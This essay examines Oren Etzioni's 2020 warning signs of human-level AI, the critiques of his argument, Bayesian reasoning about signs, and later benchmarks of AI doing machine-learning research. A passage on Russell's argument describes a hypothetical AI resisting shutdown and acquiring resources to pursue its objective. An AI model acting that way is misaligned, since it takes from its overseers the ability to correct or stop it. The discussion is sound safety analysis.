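# Warning signs of human-level AI proposed by skeptics, and whether they have appeared

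## Oren Etzioni's 2020 list and the dispute it answered

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers and philosophers think superintelligence could destroy humanity, and that work to prevent this should start long before anyone can build it. Skeptics have answered that the danger is too remote to plan for. A few have also named developments that would show human-level AI was getting close.

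In February 2020, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a list of four warning signs in MIT Technology Review: AI that formulates its own learning problems, self-driving cars at human level, AI doctors, and AI capable of substantive conversation. He called them canaries, after the birds that coal miners carried to detect bad air before it harmed people. He argued that the signs would appear early enough to leave "ample time" for precautions. Other skeptics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher François Chollet, set their own tests.

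Etzioni was then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and a professor at the University of Washington, and had worked on web search, online comparison shopping and machine reading. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up the institute in 2014. According to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* (2016), Allen wanted it to pursue AI's benefits and to counter the idea, spread by Hollywood and some researchers, that AI could threaten humanity. So Etzioni had been involved in the dispute for years before he wrote his list.

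### The warning and the first replies

The argument took its modern form in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Bostrom expected that once AI could do good scientific work in fields like computer science, the work of improving AI would become increasingly automated, and that superintelligence would probably follow soon after the first human-level system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek issued a similar warning in a joint article.

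*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, reprints Russell's argument. A machine pursues an objective that people gave it. People are bad at writing down everything they care about, so the objective will leave things out. If the outcome depends on n variables and the objective mentions only k of them, with k smaller than n, a machine that optimizes hard will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people cared about one of those, they lose it. A capable enough machine will also try to stay running and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. None of this requires malice or consciousness. Russell compared it to King Midas getting exactly what he asked for.

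Neither Bostrom nor Russell claimed that human-level AI was close. Bostrom thought AI researchers put too little probability on late dates. He wanted safety work to start early because it might be slow. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), published by the World Economic Forum, estimated that the necessary research and coordination would take several decades.

Brooks, who had co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He said a malevolent machine would need intentions and a deep understanding of people, and machines built with the deep learning of the day had neither. The Roomba, perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world, could not tell a human from any other obstacle. Brooks also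 cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI. Experts and non-experts had predicted much the same dates, with a strong tendency to put the arrival 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. Sotala replied that if so, nobody should be confident that human-level AI was centuries away either.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the comparison that skeptics repeated most. In remarks quoted in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a serious problem hundreds of years from now, once people had colonized the planet. Ng also gave technical reasons in his answer to the Quora question *Is AI an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, which HuffPost republished.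 He wrote that nearly all the economic value of deep learning came from training on examples that people had labeled, and that labeled data was scarce. He thought fear of evil AI was already drawing policymakers' attention away from job losses.

Russell answered Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He argued that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defense, because when to begin depends on how long the preparation takes as well as when the danger arrives. He added that companies and governments were already spending heavily to make AI more capable, whereas nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars.

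### Etzioni's case: intelligence without autonomy

Etzioni agreed with Brooks and Ng about the timing, but his main argument was about the nature of AI. In the essay *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he took issue with Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. He wrote that the dystopian picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", and he compared expecting an AI program to start pursuing its own purposes to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He pointed out that the software of the time could not pass a fourth-grade science test, and warned that people could die if unjustified fear held back useful advances.

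He developed the distinction further in a 2017 lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, using a two-by-two table. Teenagers drinking on a Saturday night have high autonomy and low intelligence. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, has high intelligence and low autonomy, because it can choose its next move but cannot decide to play a different game. Computer viruses have no intelligence and do their damage by spreading on their own. In weapons, too, autonomy frightened him, while he thought intelligence might prevent the killing of innocent civilians. He also wanted an "impregnable" off switch on every AI system.

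Besides disagreeing about dates, Etzioni and Russell disagreed about machines that have no purposes of their own. Etzioni thought such a machine was a tool. Russell argued that even a system that only pursues the goal its makers chose has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it will fail at the goal if they do.

Each system in Etzioni's lecture fit clearly into one corner of his table. Developers have since built agents, which have at least some of both qualities. An agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are systems trained to predict text.

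### The 2016 survey

Etzioni also wanted figures, and those in circulation came largely from Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked researchers when machines would match a typical person at most human jobs. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The sample was open to criticism. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most-cited authors in AI. But the most-cited authors on their own gave dates close to the whole sample's, with a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070.

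In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records the details. The survey used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including social skills, and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 percent) replied.

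| Answer | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He added the last two rows together and wrote that for about 92 percent of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He also printed some of their comments, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeats several of them. One fellow expected superintelligence to take centuries, "but not never". Another called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and compared him to Donald Trump.

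The magazine soon ran a rebuttal by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and by Russell. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) mainly objected that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the leading researchers who answered, a small group of 29, saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad on balance or catastrophic. Russell had taken part in Etzioni's survey and ticked "more than 25 years", but he was still worried. He and Dafoe wrote that Etzioni's logic would also justify ignoring climate change. They added that the headline could just as easily have announced that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

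Dafoe and Russell seem to be right about the inference. A date is evidence about danger only if one assumes that distant dangers do not matter, and that was the point in dispute. The dates in the two surveys hardly conflict. Most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had already put a 50 percent chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away, so one would expect most of Etzioni's to say the same about superintelligence, which is a higher bar. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* also reports that the answers look similar if Etzioni's question is read as asking for the date of a 90 percent chance, though it warns that the questions are hard to match. Etzioni himself blurred the difference between human-level AI and superintelligence a few weeks later, when he told Scientific American that he had asked the fellows about a computer "as smart as people are in the broad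 sense".

In a conciliatory reply dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologized for quoting the Trump remark and said that he and his critics agreed that data was needed and that the media had distorted Bostrom's work. On their remaining differences, he wrote that "time will tell".

### The canaries

By 2020, Etzioni wanted to use agreed warning signs to make the debate over human-level AI empirical. "I got tired after a while of this speculative back and forth," he said that October in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), an interview with the philosopher John Etchemendy. He would say that human-level AI was a long way off, others would say that it could come in five years, and neither could prove the other wrong. If the warning signs appeared, he argued, AI was "a lot closer than we thought". If they did not, the danger remained hypothetical and decades or even centuries away.

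In *How to Know If Artificial Intelligence Is About to Destroy Civilization* (2020), Etzioni opens with Bostrom's and Tegmark's books and replaces their question with another: "What would alert us that superintelligence is indeed around the corner?" He immediately rejects two popular answers.

The first is the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Etzioni thought the test was important but came too late as a warning, because a machine that passes would show that human-level AI has already arrived, and many computer scientists expect superintelligence to follow quickly. When Etchemendy objected that programs do well on Turing tests by fooling people, Etzioni agreed and said he meant a test conducted by a careful, methodical judge who knows the technology's weaknesses.

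Etzioni did not count victories at games such as Go, poker and Quake as warning signs, because people had done most of the work. DeepMind's engineers framed Go as a problem that a machine could learn from and designed the method of solving it, and AlphaGo "merely ran the algorithm". Its successor AlphaZero taught itself world-class Go in a few hours, but by Etzioni's account it had not substantially broadened its scope since 2017. He made the same argument about machine learning as a whole, saying that scientists and engineers do most of the work and the machine does only "the last mile of learning".

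A canary must therefore show more than skill at a task people have set up, but less than full human-level AI. Etzioni named four such canaries.

- **Learning problems.** An AI system decides for itself what to learn and puts the task in a form that a machine can learn from.
- **Self-driving cars.** AI drives as well as people do, including in situations it has rarely met.
- **AI doctors.** AI approximates a human doctor across the wide range of the job, well beyond reading medical images.
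- **Conversation.** An assistant like Amazon's Alexa holds a substantive dialogue on a rich topic, which would amount to passing a limited version of the Turing test.

None of these signs is a benchmark, the fixed set of tasks AI researchers usually use to score and compare systems, and Etzioni set no passing score for any of them. He called the list "illustrative rather than comprehensive".

Etzioni first concluded that none of the warning signs on his list had appeared. AI was "decades away from the versatile abilities of a five-year-old child", and until that changed, Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars was "entirely correct". He argued that talk of doom without such evidence distracted from AI's effects on employment and from discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. He also rejected the idea, which he attributed to Bostrom, that people must plan for very improbable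 catastrophes as though they were inevitable. He likened it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should act as if God exists because the cost of being wrong is infinite. Infinite costs can justify anything, he wrote, since one can just as well imagine a god who punishes every Christian act.

His second conclusion was that after a canary collapsed, people would have "ample time" before human-level AI arrived to build reliable off switches and settle which red lines AI must not cross. He wrote of "a canary" in the singular, which suggests that one collapse would be enough to start the work. He did not say how many years "ample" meant or argue for the interval. Aryeh Englander, who summarized the article for the Effective Altruism Forum the week it appeared, saw that Etzioni's argument depended on this interval. Englander wrote in *New article from Oren Etzioni* (2020) that Etzioni seemed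 to accept that superintelligence would be incredibly dangerous if nobody prepared for it, and that it would be too late to start preparing once human-level AI existed. If the time between the first collapse and human-level AI turned out to be short, then by Etzioni's own reasoning people should have started worrying much sooner.

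## What a warning sign can show, and how to judge whether it has appeared

Etzioni never set his argument out formally, but it has four steps:

1. Human-level AI is not near.
2. At least one warning sign will appear before it arrives.
3. The sign will leave enough time to prepare.
4. Preparation can therefore wait until a sign appears.

The first three are premises and the fourth is the conclusion. A commenter on Englander's notes reconstructed the argument in almost the same way and, like Englander, saw that it depends heavily on premise 3.

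Premise 1 matters less than one might expect. If a sign is certain to come first and leave enough time, waiting is safe whether human-level AI is ten years away or a hundred. Etzioni's main evidence for premise 1 was that none of his signs had appeared, but that is good evidence only if human-level AI is unlikely to arrive without them.

He also assumed that people would recognize a sign and act on it, and that they would lose nothing important by starting late.

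### How much a sign should change an estimate

A warning sign is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. It depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the sign is if human-level AI is near than if it is far off. The rule is simplest when written with odds:

odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that human-level AI is near, meaning within ten years. The odds are then 1 to 9. Suppose also that the sign has a 60% chance of having appeared by now if human-level AI is near, and a 20% chance if it is far off. (These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.) The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. If the sign has appeared, the odds become 3 to 9, and the probability rises from 10% to 25%.

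The sign has a 40% chance of being absent if human-level AI is near and an 80% chance if it is far off. If it has not appeared, the odds that human-level AI is near therefore halve to 1 to 18, a probability of 1 in 19, or about 5%.

On these figures, the sign has a 24% chance of having appeared, and the average of 25% and 5%, weighted by the chance of ending up at each, is the original 10%. It is therefore inconsistent to treat a sign's absence as reassuring and its appearance as meaningless. Etzioni accepted this when he said that the signs, if they appeared, would mean AI was closer than he had thought.

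Other figures give quite different results, again starting from 10%:

| Chance of the sign if human-level AI is near | Chance if it is far off | Estimate if the sign appears | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 57% | 4% |
| 95% | 20% | 35% | 0.7% |

Etzioni wanted to dismiss the danger while the warning signs were missing and to take it seriously once one appeared. He therefore needed signs that would rarely appear if human-level AI were far off, so that seeing one would be alarming, and that would almost always appear if it were near, so that their absence would be reassuring.

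Nobody knows all the ways of doing a task, so it is hard to judge beforehand how likely a sign would be to appear if human-level AI were far off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, discussed this problem in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Some people once thought that a computer would need to be well on the way to general intelligence before it could win the world chess championship. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they learned something about progress in AI, but mostly that programmers could win at chess with techniques of little use elsewhere. Yudkowsky expected more such surprises, because the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. AlphaGo worried him more than Deep Blue did, because its designers had used fairly general methods.

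The strength of a warning sign depends partly on how developers built the system that shows it. An AI doctor made of thousands of hand-written rules would be weaker evidence than one that had learned medicine from textbooks and cases, even if the two treated patients equally well.

Etzioni's four signs overlap, so together they provide less evidence than four independent signs would. An AI doctor has to interview patients and consult colleagues, so it needs most of what the conversation sign requires, and better language models would help with both. If the signs were independent, meaning they were connected only through how near human-level AI is, each would triple the odds, and all four would raise the estimate from 10% (odds of 1:9) to 90% (odds of 9:1). Suppose instead that once one sign has appeared, each of the other three is 90% likely if human-level AI is near and 80% likely if it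 is far off. Each of those three then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, and all four signs together raise the estimate from 10% to about 32%. If a single advance were certain to produce all four, the last three would add nothing and the estimate would stay at 25%, where the first sign had put it.

The overlap also weakens the case Etzioni made in 2020 from the absence of four warning signs, because machines' poor grasp of language was enough to explain at least two of those absences. Driving is probably the most independent of the four signs, because it also depends on perception and real-time control.

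### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky wrote his essay more than two years before Etzioni's article, in reply to people who wanted to put off safety work until human-level AI was closer. Most of it concerns how people react to evidence. He described a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it, even when it made them cough. In later variations, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people in a group try to look calm while they check whether anyone else is worried, so everyone sees calm faces.

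A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, and Yudkowsky could not remember an alarm that had turned out to be real. He predicted that there would never be a fire alarm for human-level AI, because even if there were plenty of evidence, someone could always argue that the latest achievement had been easier than it looked.

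If he was right, Etzioni's conclusion fails even if all three of Etzioni's premises are true, because people would go on arguing after the sign appeared.

Yudkowsky also disputed premise 1, the claim that human-level AI is not near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky conceded that people had also said "fifty years" when the true answer was fifty years. He argued that an expert who cannot see how to do something feels much the same about it whether it is a few years away or fifty. Outsiders are even less able to judge, because the date depends on what the leading project knows, and most people in a field know less than that.

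These two cases were hand-picked, so they do not show how often confident experts are wrong. A reader who worked on applications of AI, and expected human-level AI later than Yudkowsky did, made a better objection. She granted that a secret project might be further along than outsiders knew, but thought the argument was not probabilistic enough, because the absence of evidence should still lower the estimate somewhat. The worked example supports her, since the missing sign cuts the estimate roughly in half, though the remaining 5% is still well above zero.

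Yudkowsky doubted that most confident forecasts came from any model of progress. Someone who can rule out human-level AI for decades should be able to rule out much smaller achievements for two years. At a conference where well-known AI researchers had agreed that human-level AI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and the other named a score on a test of common sense.

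He also cited a survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Respondents who were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave an even chance of it happening within 121 years. Others were asked about every task instead of every occupation, and they gave an even chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that respondents were inventing answers. Readers suggested a less damning explanation, which was that those asked about occupations had first given dates for several particular jobs, including one they expected to be automated late, and may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent. Even so, estimates that differ by 77 years depending on how the question is asked cannot justify much confidence in premise 1.

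According to Yudkowsky, prominent researchers had in effect already published what would convince them that human-level AI was imminent: seeing how to build it with their current tools, finding that their work no longer felt difficult, or being impressed by an AI's intelligence in conversation. He thought the last of these would mean human-level AI had already arrived. That now looks too strong, because chatbots have impressed many people in conversation while researchers have continued to disagree about whether they amount to human-level AI. One reader returned to Yudkowsky's essay to ask whether ChatGPT counted.

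Etzioni's list improved on these private impressions because other people could check it. MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, noted in its *March 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that Etzioni thought human-level AI too distant to deserve much thought, but credited him with moving the debate "in a very positive direction" by naming observations that would change his mind.

Some of the essay's readers considered whether an agreed list of signs could serve as the missing alarm. One remarked that people leave buildings when an alarm sounds partly because schools have drilled them to, and suggested that a community might train itself to respond to a chosen advance in AI, even a somewhat arbitrary one. Another proposed asking researchers what their personal alarm would be, and a third wanted to ask as well how much warning it would give. Etzioni said what his alarm would be, but not how much warning it would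 give.

Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, argued that people usually respond to a risk gradually rather than all waiting for an alarm. They respond as evidence builds up, discussion grows and a few of them are brave enough to call it a problem. If that is right, a disputed sign can still be useful, because it can persuade some people and start a debate. But a gradual response may also be slow. Yudkowsky remained pessimistic. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of his later book with Nate Soares, describes humanity's reaction to the warnings so far as closer to "no response" than to a bad response, and says that even a large and fairly unambiguous warning might produce only a minimal or clumsy reaction.

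### Signs that come too late

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, accepted most of what Etzioni wrote about the signs but rejected his conclusion. In *Response to Oren Etzioni*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 27 February 2020, he agreed that victories in games were weak evidence, and that AI doctors, substantive conversation, and AI that framed its own learning problems would be warning signs. He guessed that the last was probably more than ten years away. But he thought that human-level AI would probably be very close by the time any of these three existed, and he asked why anyone would want to wait until then to prepare.

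Kokotajlo objected to premise 3, the claim that a sign would leave enough time. He accused Etzioni of contradicting himself by promising ample time after signs that were meant to show human-level AI was not far away. This is a little unfair, because Etzioni had called the canaries an "early warning". But Etzioni had also introduced them as an answer to the question of what would show that superintelligence was "around the corner", and it is hard to see how one event could show that and still leave ample time.

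A sign that comes early enough to give decades of warning will often appear in worlds where human-level AI is still far off, so its likelihood ratio is low and people can reasonably discount it. A later sign is more convincing but leaves less time. Etzioni rejected Go as too weak a sign and the Turing test as too late, and he needed his four canaries to fall in between. Whether any sign does depends on how quickly AI improves after it appears, and he offered no evidence about that. Kokotajlo complained that Etzioni claimed to be empirical but was guessing the order in which technologies would arrive, just like the people he criticized. That objection also applies to premise 2.

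Premise 3 also depends on how long preparation takes. Kokotajlo called Etzioni's talk of off switches and red lines naive, because researchers had already written at length about why such measures would not be enough. He thought preparation might take many years. One reader added that some of this work loses its value if it comes late. Several lines of research might lead to human-level AI, and some may produce systems that are easier to make safe. Finding out which ones do is useful only while researchers can still choose between them.

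Englander noted, in Etzioni's favor, that some preparation will happen before the signs appear, because companies can't put self-driving cars on ordinary roads or AI doctors in ordinary clinics without first solving limited versions of the safety problem. Englander left open whether those solutions would work for far more capable systems.

Kokotajlo argued against waiting by applying Etzioni's reasoning to disease, in a post written two weeks before the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. Nobody knows when the next pandemic will come, but a local outbreak will always come first. By that logic, the US could cut the budget of its public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and restore it when an outbreak began to spread.

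The comparison with pandemics shows that even a reliable warning sign is no reason to wait if the danger follows faster than people can prepare. It cannot show that AI is such a case. Doctors knew from earlier epidemics how fast a disease can spread, but nobody has seen human-level AI arrive. The cases also differ because everyone agrees that pandemics happen. Still, the burden of proof seems to fall on whoever wants to wait, because they are relying on having enough time to prepare after the sign appears.

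### The charge of Pascal's wager

Etzioni also defended waiting by comparing the opposing view to Pascal's wager. That view holds that preparation should begin now even if human-level AI is almost certainly far away.

Kokotajlo replied that the probabilities were not tiny. He put the chance of human-level AI arriving soon well above the chance that a given person will be in a car accident today or lose a house to fire, and people wear seat belts and buy insurance without relying on a Pascalian argument. He added that preparing early makes sense even if human-level AI is certain to come late, as long as the preparation will take a long time. Dafoe and Russell had already quoted Bostrom's statement that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and a commenter on Englander's notes thought that Etzioni had misread Bostrom on this point.

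Etzioni was right that infinite harm can justify anything, but his critics' argument did not depend on it. In the worked example, someone who begins at 10% and sees no sign still has a probability of about 5%, and a 5% chance of a finite disaster is an ordinary reason to spend money on prevention. The counterpart to the imagined god who punishes Christians would be an equally large catastrophe that safety research was equally likely to cause, and there is no obvious candidate. Etzioni had warned in 2014 that unjustified fear could lead to deaths by delaying useful technology. That is a serious harm, but we can weigh it against the benefits in the usual way.

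Etzioni's charge still leaves open the question of how improbable a disaster must be before it can be ignored. Englander, who had studied Pascal's wager at length, knew of no principled place to draw that line and suspected that there might not be one. This would matter if the risk from AI were near the line, but Etzioni gave no probability that would put it there, and in his own 2016 survey six of the eighty fellows expected superintelligence within 25 years.

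### Choosing signs by asking experts

Etzioni picked his canaries by intuition. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, credited him with the idea and tried to find a better way to choose them. Their paper, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), proposes looking for milestones that many other milestones depend on. If one ability makes ten others possible, its arrival should warn of rapid progress to come. In their method, experts name the milestones, map which ones support which others, and pick out those that directly support the most others.

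To identify warning signs of human-level AI, Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed 25 experts. They defined human-level AI as AI that matches an average adult in the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Fourteen of the experts worked on machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest came from fields including philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and animal cognition. Because nobody has expertise in the path to human-level AI, the interviewers did not ask for milestones directly. They asked questions the experts were better able to answer, such as what deep learning would never be able to do. They then turned each limitation into an ability that AI would have to gain, which produced a list of 34 abilities.

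Some of the 34 were fairly concrete, such as grammar, reading comprehension and answering questions about images. Others were broad, such as common sense and causal reasoning. Two come close to Etzioni's first canary: learning and exploring in a self-directed way, and finding the right measure of success for a complex task.

The map consisted of the abilities and arrows between them. An arrow from one ability to another meant that progress on the first made progress on the second more likely. Cremer and Whittlestone found two abilities with far more outgoing arrows than the rest:

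- **Symbol-like representations.** The system turns what it perceives into separate, abstract pieces that it can recombine. On the map, this supports grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- **Flexible memory.** The system stores knowledge in a form that it can retrieve, update and reuse. This supports learning continuously from changing data, reinterpreting old information, reasoning by analogy, and acting where rewards come long after the actions that earned them.

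*Artificial Canaries* (2021), a longer version of the paper, added a third canary, the ability to use concepts for things not visible in a scene, such as number or a person's intentions. It also allowed a second kind of canary, a bottleneck to one very important milestone.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged several weaknesses in their work. They had drawn the map themselves, although the method calls for a group of experts, and they called it one of many possible maps. They noted that experts may exaggerate the importance of their own field, and that a good map might speed up the development of AI by showing researchers what to work on. They suggested setting a low bar for what counts as a canary, because missing a real warning seemed worse to them than watching a false one. They also admitted that the approach assumes some delay between a canary and what follows, and that progress after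 a canary might sometimes be very rapid. This assumption is premise 3, which their more careful method of choosing signs still requires.

By December 2026, AI had met several of the 34 milestones. Language models write grammatical sentences, follow the plots of long texts, answer open-ended questions about images and prove new theorems. The canaries are harder to score. Models routinely reason about numbers and intentions when people describe a situation to them. Agents have some flexible memory because they can save notes and consult them later, but most of a model's learning still happens in training runs that developers finish before anyone uses it. Researchers disagree about whether models have symbol-like representations, which depends on their internal workings.

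This is a problem for the map, on which grammar and mathematical reasoning depend on symbol-like representations. Either models acquired such representations without anyone being able to confirm it, or they did not need them. Nobody got a warning in either case. Etzioni's signs, such as self-driving cars, are cruder but easier to observe.

### Three questions to ask of a sign

Deciding whether a sign has appeared means answering three questions:

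1. What threshold did its author write?
2. Have AI systems passed the threshold in tests?
3. Have they passed it in use?

The threshold is the level of performance at which the author said the sign would count. The original wording matters because people often change their minds about what a task demands once a machine can do it. Sometimes they are right to, as with Deep Blue. But finding that a task was easier than expected lowers the sign's likelihood ratio without changing whether the sign appeared. Etzioni set no passing scores, so his wording leaves room for interpretation.

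A system passes in tests if it meets the threshold in a benchmark, a simulation or a controlled study. Tests allow a fair comparison with people, who can attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. But developers can tailor their systems to the tests. One reader of Kokotajlo's reply cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people try to score well on it. The reader would have been more impressed by a machine that held up under free questioning from an expert who knew its likely weak points than by a human-level score on a test with a rigid format.

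A system passes in use if it meets the threshold while doing real work under ordinary conditions. This is closer to what Etzioni had in mind for doctors, who must cope with "unanticipated circumstances" that no test designer thought to include. But systems can be missing from ordinary use for reasons unrelated to ability. Englander noted that developers might have a capability but be unable to deploy it because of safety concerns. Laws, costs and public distrust can also prevent deployment. If a country bans AI doctors, even very capable ones will be absent from its clinics, yet the ban may not slow the research that leads to human-level AI.

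## AI that formulates its own learning problems

Etzioni's first warning sign was AI that formulates its own learning problems, which means turning a task into a goal, data and a measure of error. He told Stanford HAI that this was probably the most interesting sign on his list, and Etchemendy thought it was the best.

### Penguins and student drivers

Etzioni's article, which Kokotajlo's *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints in full, compares machine learning to penguins feeding their young. The adult catches a fish, digests it and regurgitates it into the chick's mouth, so it would be odd to say that the chick knows how to fish. Etzioni thought it just as odd to say that machines learn when scientists and engineers prepare everything they learn from.

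Etzioni contrasted this with a person learning to drive. The learner has a "personal motivation", to stop depending on their parents, and plans to take driver's education and practice on weekends. They pick a specific target, such as getting better at parallel parking. They label their own data by noticing when the angle was wrong, and they use their instructor's advice about the side mirrors. "Humans identify, frame, and shape learning problems," he wrote, and he thought machines could not even remotely do any of this.

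In the Stanford interview, he described the warning sign more specifically as a program that chose something to learn, labeled the data and wrote the loss function.

A loss function is a formula that turns a model's mistakes into one number. Training means adjusting the model to make that number smaller. For parallel parking, the formula might be:

loss = (angle to the curb)² + w × (distance from the curb)²

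The weight w sets how much distance matters compared with angle. Once someone has written the formula, a computer can reduce the loss without knowing why people park cars. It is harder to decide to measure angle and distance, choose w, and notice that the formula has no penalty for hitting the car behind. A machine that reduced this loss to zero might often hit that car, a small example of the trouble Russell expected from objectives that leave something out.

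One reader of Kokotajlo's reply noticed that Russell's list of breakthroughs needed for human-level AI included a similar ability, discovering actions automatically. Etzioni and Russell may have roughly agreed about what AI still lacked, though they disagreed about the danger.

### From a goal to a trained model

The work Etzioni described breaks down into about seven steps. The last column of the table describes agents at the leading AI companies.

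| Step | In 2020 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a goal | People chose it | People choose the main goal, and agents choose smaller goals that serve it |
| Define success | People wrote the loss function and the tests | Agents can write both once they know the goal |
| Gather and label data | People collected the data and, outside language modeling, labeled most of it | Agents write code to collect and clean data, and models label examples or make new ones |
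| Pick a method | People picked it, or had software search among options they had laid out | Agents propose methods and write the code |
| Train | Machines did this | Machines do this, and agents start the runs and repair them when they fail |
| Judge the result | Software computed a score and people interpreted it | Agents analyze results and write them up, and people decide which to pursue |
| Choose the next goal | People chose it | Agents choose the next experiment within a project, and people set priorities |

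By 2020 researchers had been automating the choice of method for years. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to design others. The first network proposed a design, software trained that design on labeled images, and the resulting accuracy served as the first network's reward. The search tried 12,800 designs, using 800 graphics processors at once. AutoML-Zero, which Google researchers posted less than two weeks after Etzioni's article appeared, started from basic mathematical operations and evolved whole learning algorithms. It rediscovered small neural networks and a standard way of training them. In both projects people chose the images, the labels and the score, so neither came close to meeting Etzioni's threshold.

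POET, a program that researchers at Uber built in 2019, is harder to reconcile with Etzioni's claim that machines could not even remotely formulate their own learning problems. It invented obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, kept the ones that were neither too easy nor too hard, trained walkers on them, and then invented more. POET was choosing its own learning problems, although only from combinations of gaps, stumps and rough ground that people had designed. Etzioni's claim was therefore a little too strong when he made it.

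Kokotajlo raised another exception, GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Its developers collected a large amount of text from the web and trained the model to predict the next word. Nobody had to label the text, because the next word is already in it. Kokotajlo thought this involved very little spoon-feeding, and wrote that he had received much more in his own education. He was right about the labels, and not needing them removed much of the bottleneck that Ng had described. But people still picked the text and the loss function, which was the same for every document.

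### Competitions, replications and machine-written papers

Once language models could write and run code, researchers began testing them as machine-learning engineers. In 2024, OpenAI built the benchmark MLE-bench from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model. An agent receives the data, a task description and the scoring rule, and the benchmark compares its score with those of the people who entered the competition. At release, the best agent did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. In January 2026, an agent called ML-Master 2.0 reached 56.4%.

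PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, requires an agent to replicate 20 recent machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. OpenAI and the researchers who wrote the papers divided the work into 8,316 small requirements for grading. The best agent at the time averaged 21%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1.

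In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven research-engineering tasks. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. The experts seemed much better than the agents at using what they had learned from their first few attempts.

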